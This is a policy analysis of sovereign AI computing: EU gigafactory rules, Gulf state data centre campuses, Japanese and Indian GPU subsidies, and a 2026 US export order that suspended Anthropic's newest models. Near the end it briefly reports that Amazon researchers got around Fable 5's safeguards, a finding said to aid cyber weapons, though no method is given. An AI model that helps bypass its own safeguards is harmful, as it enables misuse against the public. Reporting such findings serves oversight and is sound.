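Spreading seven sites across at least seven countries gives more governments a reason to pay, but it limits the size of any one cluster. The rules also let a consortium divide a gigafactory between countries. A large gigafactory needs 100,000 H100 equivalents, with at least 75,000 in one place, so a project with 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another would qualify. The EU would then fund the two sites in proportion to their size, or equally if both were full-sized.

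Judges may give a higher impact score to projects that strengthen several national AI industries. But sites with fewer than 75,000 H100 equivalents don't count towards a project's scale score, so adding a small site for political reasons doesn't raise that score.

Dividing the computing between distant sites matters most for pre-training, because a single run is difficult to split. China Unicom's 300-kilometre trial lost little output, but distances between European countries are often longer. The division would have little effect on inference and much reinforcement learning. If smaller customers are to be the main users, as Sieker recommends, spreading the sites is less of a drawback than it first appears.

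Seven smaller sites are also easier to power than one site with the same total demand, especially near cities such as Frankfurt and Dublin, where new data centres already strain the grid. By the second stage, medium gigafactories need at least 120 megawatts for their computing equipment and large ones 150, unless a bidder can justify less. Together, all seven would need about 930 megawatts, roughly what one of the largest American AI campuses uses.

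The first stage needs only about 15 to 50 megawatts per site, but it has to be ready within 18 months. That is less time than Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100-megawatt data centre to take in any of the ten countries they compared. Smaller sites should be quicker, but a consortium starting without permits or a grid connection would probably miss the deadline. Yet power counts for only 8 of the 100 technical points, and a bid needs at least 5 of those 8 to stay in the competition.

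The deadline favours places with spare electrical capacity from older industry. Kajaani's data centre is in a former paper mill, and Sines had a large coal power station until 2021. Such sites can open sooner, but their number limits how fast Europe can add gigafactories, even where money and customers exist.

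## The Gulf states' data centre campuses

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, state-backed companies own the sites, and foreign AI companies are supposed to rent most of the space. This is the reverse of the European arrangement.

The UAE is one of the two largest disclosed spenders on sovereign AI, and its main vehicle is G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company. Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), its sovereign wealth fund. The state oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, according to TradeArabia's *Aramco acquires 49pc stake in Saudi PIF company Humain* (2026).

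### How much of it exists

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete by 8 December 2026. That is 19 months after the unveiling, which is fast even for the UAE, where Carnegie estimates 22 months from approval to running chips. But the two buildings account for only 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and they may not yet contain working chips.

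The UAE also has a much smaller system, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. CNAS lists it as operational, with Oracle running it for the emirate's government on infrastructure from Core42, G42's cloud business. Its 4,000 or so Blackwell GPUs would draw about 9 megawatts.

Saudi Arabia has announced more but built less. Humain wants 3 gigawatts by 2030 and has plans for more than 6. The 6-gigawatt campus was still at an early stage in September 2026, when Humain brought in a contractor to help with planning (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). The clearest evidence of committed money is two state loans, worth up to $667 million in total, that Humain signed in November. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the smaller loan pays for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and the larger one for grid connections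 that could serve 1 gigawatt. Neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

| Stage at the end of 2026 | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus | 3 GW by 2030, with plans for more than 6 GW |
| Financed or under contract | 1 GW under construction | Chips for about 25 MW, grid for up to 1 GW, building contract for 250 MW |
| Powered, with chips | About 9 MW in the sovereign cloud; 200 MW of finished buildings, chips undisclosed | An inference centre with 19,000 Groq chips; 14 MW of Nvidia chips due to start arriving |
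| In paid use | The sovereign cloud; no figure for the campus | No published figure; the largest known leases are preliminary |

The Groq chips, which an American company designed to run trained models, came from Aramco's side of the merger (Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*). The Nvidia chips are the first part of an 84-megawatt expansion that Humain announced in October. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the first stage at about 6,000 B300s, with 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips to follow in 2027.

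A rough estimate puts the cost of Humain's 3-gigawatt target at about $80 billion. A B300 needs about 2.3 kilowatts, so each 100 megawatts is enough for some 43,000 of them, worth $1.7 billion at the $40,000 per GPU assumed earlier. The building would add about $1 billion, judging by a Riyadh contract that Humain put out to tender in October (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). Humain's identifiable new money is $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco, the two loans, and $2.5 billion that it hopes to raise from investors, or about 7% of the total. Tenants that bring their own chips would reduce the bill, but Humain would still need about $30 billion for the buildings.

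### Landlord and tenant

The Gulf model protects the host because the tenant supplies the chips, which lose value quickly. Suppose a state company builds a 100-megawatt hall for $1 billion and expects it to last 20 years. The hall costs it $50 million a year, whether or not anyone uses it. If the company also buys $1.7 billion of chips with a four-year life, the annual cost rises to about $480 million. A host that leaves the chips to its tenant therefore bears about a tenth of the loss if the hall stands empty, and can look for another tenant while the building still has most of its value.

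The host also gives up most of the income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt Blackwell site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month from computing. A landlord that wanted to recover its $1 billion in eight years would charge about $10 million a month, plus the cost of power.

It is hard to tell how far G42 follows this model, because the companies have not published who owns the chips at Stargate UAE or how long the lease lasts. Humain follows it only in part. Of the 70 megawatts of Rubin chips due in 2027, 50 are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)) and 20 are for Humain's own cloud. The cloud carries the same risk as South Korea's pool, because Humain has to find users before the chips age.

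Renting to a single company that wants a whole building avoids the problems that left Chinese and South Korean machines idle. OpenAI's engineers bring their own software and need no government training to use GPUs. But a fully used building in Abu Dhabi would be weak evidence that the Emirates can build or run advanced AI themselves.

The tenant owns the models and decides which customers get the computing. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. That would be valuable, but the agencies and businesses could buy the same service from a data centre elsewhere, with somewhat more delay and less legal control over where their data is stored. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to export AI services (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)), but where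 those services use the tenant's model, most of the revenue will go to the tenant.

### What Washington asks for

The United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to the Gulf in 2023, partly because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain or rent them there. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment.

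As conditions for the campus, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. In 2025 the White House described the investment commitment as investing in, building or financing American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, matching all 5 gigawatts would take about $150 billion, though the UAE could share that cost with other investors and would own assets in return.

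Emirati money is going into American sites. In July 2026 a group including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock bought the data centre company Aligned at a valuation of $40 billion and committed another $5 billion to it (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). It is unclear whether either sum counts towards the commitment. The purchase itself adds no computing to the United States, but the further $5 billion could.

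The two governments also reserve the campus for American cloud companies and other approved providers, which limits the UAE's options if a tenant leaves. The UAE cannot take Chinese developers, who would be the obvious replacement because they are short of good chips and already rent a lot of computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

Licences were slow at first. Microsoft received one for its Emirati data centres in September 2025, four months after the presidents' announcement. G42 and Humain had to wait until November, when each could buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips or the equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements (the website Saudi Compute lists the same number for Humain). G42's full allowance would use about 80 of the campus's first 200 megawatts. Humain's was 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that it hoped to install over three years, some of them in the United States (Middle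 East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*).

The wait probably did the UAE little harm, because the buildings were not ready for another year. It may have mattered more in Saudi Arabia. Humain had planned to open its first sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said getting the chips depended on American approval (Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025)). There seems to be no public confirmation that either site opened on time. Humain was still looking for a builder for another Riyadh site eleven months after getting its licence, so chips cannot have been the only constraint.

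In 2026 Washington relaxed the rules to let certain companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without seeking approval each time, according to a Bloomberg report that the Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) published in Arabic. That makes planning easier, but a data centre building lasts through several administrations, and the next one could reverse the change. An American export order of June 2026 also covered AI models, so a Gulf state that hosts an American developer depends on Washington for the software as well as the chips. CNAS argues that national data centres shift a country's exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another", but in the Gulf the exposure grows at several layers at once.

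### National models trained elsewhere

The two countries trained their best-known models before any of these campuses opened. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory, released Falcon 180B in September 2023 after training it for about 7 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. By the rule of thumb used for SK Telecom's A.X K1, the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The GPUs in Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud could repeat it in about nine days.

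Falcon 180B briefly led a public ranking of open pre-trained models run by the AI company Hugging Face, scoring about one point more than Meta's Llama 2, which had less than half as many parameters. The institute then turned to much smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters. The first version of Jais, an Arabic model that G42 developed with Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), was also trained abroad, on a G42 supercomputer in California in 2023.

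K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, was a cheaper project. They took a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained it further on reasoning, and claimed that it performed on a par with open models many times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich found this claim overstated. Some test problems had appeared in the training data, a second model had helped K2 Think choose its answers, and the developers had run rival models at weaker settings. K2 Think was still a competent model for its size. MBZUAI built the second version, released in January 2026, on its own 70-billion-parameter model. That ended a dependence on Alibaba that had been awkward given the promise to cut AI ties with China.

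Saudi Arabia's ALLaM has a similar history. The state data authority built most of the early versions by training Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text, and Humain later took over the project. Humain's public chatbot, Humain Chat, has run on a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM since August 2025. Independent tests are scarce. The researcher Omer Nacar put 23 prompts to Humain Chat five times each and had three leading American models mark the answers. ALLaM averaged 4.92 out of 5 for generating text but 4.21 for regional dialects, where a national Arabic model ought to have an advantage. A test this small, marked by other AI models, cannot rank ALLaM against its rivals.

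There is even less evidence of use. The Abu Dhabi institute has counted more than 55 million downloads of Falcon models, but downloads are a poor guide to use. Humain is working with Microsoft to make ALLaM available to customers (MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*). That would give businesses an easy way to try the model, and their spending on it would be a much better measure of demand.

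Models like Falcon do not need the campuses, because a few thousand rented GPUs were enough. The shortage was more likely of researchers, data and users than of chips. A campus would matter for national capability if G42 or Humain used its own share of the chips to build a model much larger than Falcon, but neither has announced one.

### Speed, money and tenants

Even free power would give the campuses only a modest advantage, because electricity costs a typical American AI data centre less than 10% of its revenue, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Supporters usually start with cheap power, and EnterpriseAM reports that Humain found more than 200 sites with access to 15.6 gigawatts within two weeks of its founding, four of them next to solar plants. Getting power early is worth much more, and the UAE's 200 megawatts are evidence in its favour here. The later phases will be harder,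 because at full size the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the UAE would have to expand its grid and power stations along with it.

Patient capital is a stronger argument for the campuses lasting. Aramco's free cash flow was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026)), almost eleven times the cash it is putting into Humain this year. An owner with that much cash can keep a half-empty data hall for years when a private developer would have to sell. It can also keep a bad project going for longer.

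The evidence of tenants is stronger in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and Oracle were attached to the UAE's first gigawatt from the start. Khazna, the G42-backed company building the campus infrastructure, says the war with Iran has not slowed customer demand, though it has an interest in saying so because it is looking for tenants. In Saudi Arabia, the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*), and the deal with the unnamed American customer still needs a final contract. Together they would fill about 3% of Humain's 3-gigawatt target. Amazon and Microsoft are also expanding in the kingdom, which shows that there is demand for computing there, but they will not necessarily rent from Humain.

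### Dependence, war and Neom

OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. This does not mean OpenAI will leave Abu Dhabi, where it says it is making good progress, but it does show how quickly one tenant's plans can change. Gulf state funds are among OpenAI's backers, which gives the UAE some influence over its tenant. But if OpenAI ran into trouble, the UAE could lose rent and the value of its shares at the same time.

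The war is a more immediate danger. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. After those strikes, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

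Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan as a result. The first phase would go ahead with added protection, and a network of sites around the country would probably replace the rest of the single campus. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls, and mountain facilities for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would make the largest training runs harder, as it would for the EU's gigafactories, and each new site would need its own grid connection and cooling, which could cause delays. Because speed is the UAE's main advantage, those delays could hurt it more than the added construction costs.

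Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war's effect on a 100-megawatt Emirati site:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Return compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

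The UAE ranks first of the ten countries without the war and sixth in the long-war case. Both scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. The same paper cites an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, five times the rate in the long-war case. Prices are often highest at the start of a war, so that rate may not last, but a tenant deciding on a ten-year lease has to guess whether it will.

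Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clarity about American rules, these projects risk becoming high-tech property with no servers. A stranded project in the Gulf could therefore be an empty building. It would cost less than a hall full of ageing chips, as the example above shows, but it would also leave behind less experience of running AI chips.

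Saudi Arabia has a recent precedent in Neom, the $500 billion Red Sea development it announced in 2017. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a city 170 kilometres long. By 2024 the length planned for 2030 had reportedly shrunk to 2.4 kilometres, and the PIF wrote down the value of its largest construction projects by about $8 billion that year. The fund is now moving money from construction into AI. One of Humain's sites is at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, where it is building 100 megawatts with the Saudi developer DataVolt. The planned campus would have 1.5 gigawatts, and the first 100 megawatts should be available in 2028 (NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026)).

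The comparison with The Line counts against Humain in one respect, because the same owner is again announcing far more capacity than it has signed customers for, and has shown that it will cut a flagship project when money or enthusiasm runs short. But Humain could stop at 100 megawatts and still have a working data centre to rent, whereas 2.4 kilometres of The Line would cost a great deal and provide little more than a street. The fund that made Humain's loans also expects at least half of a project's capacity to be under contract or in advanced negotiation before it completes the financing. "Advanced negotiation" is a loose standard, however, and Nexithon Technologies points out that the return on the grid loan depends on tenants who have not yet signed.

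## Japan and India: subsidising private GPU clouds

Japan and India subsidise computing that private companies own. Japan's economy ministry pays part of what a cloud company spends on GPUs and buildings, while India's government pays part of the user's bill. In both countries, the company has to find customers for any hours that publicly supported users don't take. South Korea's leasing scheme also relies on private clouds, but the state rents the chips before looking for users.

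### Who pays for an idle chip

An illustrative cluster of 1,000 GPUs shows how the arrangements differ. It costs $61 million in total under the earlier formula's assumptions ($40,000 per GPU, a four-year life and $0.60 an hour to run). The market rent is $2.50 an hour per GPU. Planners expect customers to use 70% of the hours, but customers use only 30%. A state that owns the cluster gives the time away, as Britain does. A capital subsidy covers half the purchase price, and a user subsidy covers 40% of each bill.

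| Millions of dollars over four years | State owns the cluster | Capital subsidy | User subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pays, at 70% use | 61.0 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| State pays, at 30% use | 61.0 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Provider's profit, at 70% use | – | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| Provider's profit, at 30% use | – | −14.7 | −34.7 |
| State's cost per used hour, at 70% and 30% | $2.49 and $5.81 | $0.82 and $1.90 | $1.00 and $1.00 |

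The missing customers would have used computing worth $35 million at the market rent. Taxpayers bear that whole loss if the state owns the cluster, and the provider bears it under either subsidy. The state has already spent the capital subsidy when customers fail to appear, but it pays less user subsidy when there are fewer customers. The capital subsidy also gives the provider a $20 million windfall if the plan succeeds, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on.

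Few companies would build a cluster on the terms of the user subsidy, although it looks best for the state. The provider barely breaks even if all goes well and loses more than half its money if it doesn't. It will therefore ask for a higher price, the right to sell elsewhere or a guaranteed buyer. If the state promises to buy every hour, the provider can accept $1.74 an hour. The state then pays $61 million, as much as buying the cluster would have cost, but doesn't keep the chips.

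### Japan pays for half the machines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) succeeded the ministry that ran the Fifth Generation project. METI's cloud programme began supporting AI computing in 2023 under an economic security law, and it subsidises ordinary Nvidia GPUs. The two largest recipients are the telecoms group SoftBank and Sakura Internet, an Osaka web-hosting and cloud company. In 2024 METI offered SoftBank up to 42.1 billion yen towards an investment of about 150 billion yen. SoftBank had more than 10,000 GPUs by mid-2025.

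Sakura is a better test of the policy than SoftBank because it is much smaller and its accounts show what happened. According to Sakura Internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), the ministry is paying half the cost of the company's 113-billion-yen plan for AI computing, up to 57.5 billion yen (about $380 million at 150 yen to the dollar). That is nearly twice the company's net assets. Sakura says it could not have invested on this scale alone, which is plausible. The case for subsidising SoftBank is weaker because it could have paid for its own GPUs. By March 2026 Sakura had invested 52.1 billion yen and installed about 5,400 GPUs.

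Sakura Internet bought many of its GPUs while demand was high. Its *2025年3月期第２四半期 決算説明資料* (2024) describes strong orders and a decision to bring forward part of the plan, including 800 H100s for 6.8 billion yen and 1,072 H200s for 8.43 billion. At 150 yen to the dollar, the H200s cost about $52,000 each, including their share of the surrounding equipment, well above the $40,000 in the example.

### Sakura's bad year

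In spring 2025 a large contract ended, and Sakura's GPU revenue halved although the machines were all still there.

| Quarter | Revenue from GPU infrastructure (billion yen) | Company's operating profit (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.36 | −0.46 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.46 | −0.46 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.82 | −0.20 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.51 | 0.71 |

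Sakura forecast GPU sales of 15.8 billion yen for the year to March 2026, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, but sold 8.1 billion. The 48% shortfall is approximate because the company redefined its service categories between the forecast and the result. The shortfall lies between the median and the 80th percentile for rail projects in the UK government's data.

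Sakura Internet blamed its half-year loss on investment ahead of demand and denied that its underlying business had become less profitable (*第27期中間報告書*, 2025). The accounts partly support this. Over the full year, earnings before depreciation, interest and tax fell only from 9.1 billion yen to 8.4 billion, while the operating result fell by 4.5 billion. Most of that fall came from depreciation of its chips. Shareholders bore the cost, and by the end of May 2026 the share price was about a third of its 2024 peak, according to Bridge Report's *(3778)Sakura internet the Fiscal Year ended March 2026* (2026). The subsidy limited the loss, since without it Sakura would have had roughly twice as much of its own money in the machines.

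Sakura's recovery began in February 2026, when one large Japanese company took about 1,100 newly installed B200s until March 2028, reports 茶山 (2026), in *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地*. Four months earlier, Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, had said that B200s were hard to sell because few customers immediately needed that much performance. People close to the company said it had barely survived. In July, Tanaka wrote that every GPU was in use. Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) puts operating profit for April to June at 1.23 billion yen, more than Sakura had earned in any quarter of the previous year.

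Sakura also received public money through its customers. In April and May, it won orders worth about 6.3 billion yen from a national institution and the National Institute of Informatics, equal to a third of the GPU revenue it had forecast for the year. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that the AI startup Sakana is using Sakura's GPUs under GENIAC, a METI-backed programme for Japanese model developers. The state therefore paid for half the machines and some of the time on them, so the headline subsidy rate understates its contribution.

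The timing also makes the programme look more effective than it was. GPU rents were rising quickly by then, and many GPU clouds filled up without help from METI. The large company that rented the B200s could presumably have found computing elsewhere, at least abroad. Japan's gain from that contract is that the machines are in Japan and a Japanese company runs them.

Sakura is buying heavily near a peak for the second time. In April 2026 it said it would watch the market before investing in next-generation GPUs. Three months later its board approved about 26 billion yen for Nvidia Rubin servers, half as much as it had invested in AI computing until then. Eastmoney's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施 引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026) reports that most of the money will come from bank loans and that delivery is due in January 2027, with no date for putting the servers into service. Since then, multi-year rents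 for advanced chips have reportedly collapsed. A company whose order book is filling tends to invest at the same time as its competitors, and a subsidy proportional to spending does nothing to discourage this.

### A public machine next door

Japan also owns a comparable machine outright. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) opened ABCI 3.0 in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, in January 2025. It has 6,128 H200s, slightly more GPUs than Sakura has. Researchers and companies pay to use it. Like Fugaku, it inherited users from its predecessors, the first of which opened in 2018.

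If half of ABCI 3.0's capacity went unused, taxpayers would bear the loss, whereas shareholders bore most of Sakura's. The loss would also be harder to see, because AIST is a research institute and does not have to explain poor results to investors. Sakura is a listed company, so its shortage of customers became public within months. However, AIST can keep running an underused machine for as long as its budget lasts and give the time to researchers who could never pay Sakura's prices.

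Japan's public GPUs may also compete with the private clouds it subsidises. ABCI 3.0, run by AIST, opened a few months before Sakura's revenue fell, and METI oversees both AIST and the cloud programme. Sakura attributes the fall to the end of one contract and to stiffer price competition in general, so there is no direct evidence that ABCI took its customers. But METI should check whether the public GPUs it offers companies and the private clouds it subsidises share the same few users.

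### India pays part of the bill

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion at the late-2025 rate of 88 rupees to the dollar). Companies bid an hourly price for supplying GPUs. Approved startups, researchers and public bodies book time at a lower price, and the government pays the difference.

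Committed supply grew quickly. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round of tenders brought in ten companies and 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. By March 2026 the total had reached 38,231, according to the news agency IANS (2026). Officially, these GPUs are "onboarded", which means that a company has agreed to supply them, not that anyone is using them.

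After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees ($1.31) per GPU-hour, and about 140 rupees ($1.59) for an H100. Users pay around 65 rupees on average, and The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports a minister's figure of 92 rupees ($1.05) for an H100. The government therefore covers roughly a third to two fifths of the bill. An approved user gets an H100 for less than 40% of the open-market rental price in October 2026.

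Use is much harder to establish. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government told parliament it had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours. The 38,231 GPUs could supply that many hours in about ten days. But the total probably leaves out the companies building national models, since one of them, Sarvam AI, was due to receive 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours. The total also counts approved hours, and projects may have used fewer. A user subsidy costs the state little when use is low. If the government pays 50 rupees for each of the 9.3 million hours, it will spend about 470 million rupees, less than half a percent of the Mission's budget.

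The providers bear the shortfall in demand instead. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that the government would probably encourage providers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere at commercial rates. The providers had asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows.

Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be true. With H100s renting for $2.74, a provider that had bid $1.59 earned far more from an ordinary customer than from one the Mission sent, so fixed prices gave providers a reason to favour other customers during a shortage. The pool also includes chips that fewer engineers can program,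 such as Intel's Gaudi 2, for which the official mentioned a bid of only 57 rupees. The government could resolve the question by publishing how many hours each type of chip has been used.

India is instead shifting the risk to the government. In the next round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and then allocate it to applicants. At the average bid of 115 rupees per GPU-hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees ($570 million), nearly half of the Mission's entire budget, before any payments from users. Five years is also about as long as the chips will be worth running. India would then have to find users for all 10,000 GPUs itself, as a state that owns its cluster does. Separately, it has ordered a state-owned system of about 1.1 EFLOPS, perhaps 1,100 H100s, for a government data centre in Delhi. That is small enough for public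 bodies to fill, since they already run 78 of the first 190 approved projects.

### What the models show

The Mission has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large models that handle more than text and eight for small language models. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the second of which is large for a government-backed model. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released models for several Indian languages. Other recipients have produced a speech model and a video generator.

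The government's reply lists these releases without test scores or user numbers, so it is evidence that subsidised computing led to finished models, but little evidence of their quality. Parameter counts are a poor substitute for those figures, as Falcon 180B showed. South Korea's competition at least placed its entrants on an index that also ranks foreign models.

Sarvam plans to run open-weight models, including several from China, for customers, according to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* Sarvam presumably expects some customers to prefer the foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think critics can fairly question the plan, since the state subsidised Sarvam to build Indian models, but they put more of the blame on Indian policy. Still, running the foreign models would put Indian engineers and GPUs to work, and Sarvam could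 sell its own models to the same customers where Indian languages matter most.

India's government may benefit financially if a startup it subsidises succeeds. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is set to receive 1% to 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion.

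### Is language data the missing half?

Some critics think India's problem is that it has paid for chips without enough data to train on. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that GPUs and datasets funded separately risk becoming stranded resources. In their model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on direct spending on models and partly on data and computing together:

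*M* = 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *x* is spending on models, *a* measures how productive that spending is, and *D* and *C* are the country's capacity in data and computing, each between 0 and 1. *θ* measures how much data and computing reinforce each other. The model multiplies *D* by *C*, so computing adds nothing through this term if there is no data.

Suppose a government has two units of money to divide between computing and data, and each capacity equals 1 − e^(−spending). If it spends both units on computing, computing capacity (*C*) is 0.86, data capacity (*D*) is 0 and their product is 0. If it spends one unit on each, both capacities are 0.63 and their product is 0.40. Singh and Sengupta therefore propose joint targets of GPU utilisation above 75% and more than 40% of booked hours tied to datasets in Indian languages. They would also hold back spending on idle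 GPUs and unused datasets until the returns improve.

The model doesn't prove that data is the constraint, because the multiplication is an assumption and the paper does not estimate *θ*. Real developers also never start from zero data, since they can use public text or adapt an open-weight model. The 40% target could also exclude useful work unrelated to language, such as drug discovery. The first target is more useful, partly because it would force the government to publish utilisation figures, which Singh and Sengupta note it does not do regularly.

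Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the Mission spends more than 40% of its budget on computing, which gets cheaper without public help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. The claim about data is stronger than the claim about prices. H100 rents rose in the year to September 2026, so a startup that had waited for cheaper computing would have paid more. But Sahdev is right that a good language dataset can outlast a chip.

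New data would not necessarily fill India's idle GPUs, though. Sakura's GPUs filled within months without a new collection of Japanese text, because a large company and several public bodies had work to run and money to pay for it. Indian startups that have funding but can't find chips would gain more from faster access to H100s than from a new dataset. Researchers working on languages with little written text, however, can do little with cheap GPU-hours until someone has recorded speech in those languages.

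## The June 2026 US export order and the case for sovereign compute as insurance

A half-empty GPU cluster looks less wasteful as insurance, because a government with spare computing capacity can keep running AI after a foreign supplier cuts it off. The risk of a cutoff was hypothetical until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners.

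### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing security flaws.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for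 everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal grounds as a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

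Neither ground fits well. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rules do not count it as an export when a company in the United States gives a foreigner an ordinary compiled program, although he could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls against access to an AI model, and finds the legal framework plausible but the facts unclear.

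Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

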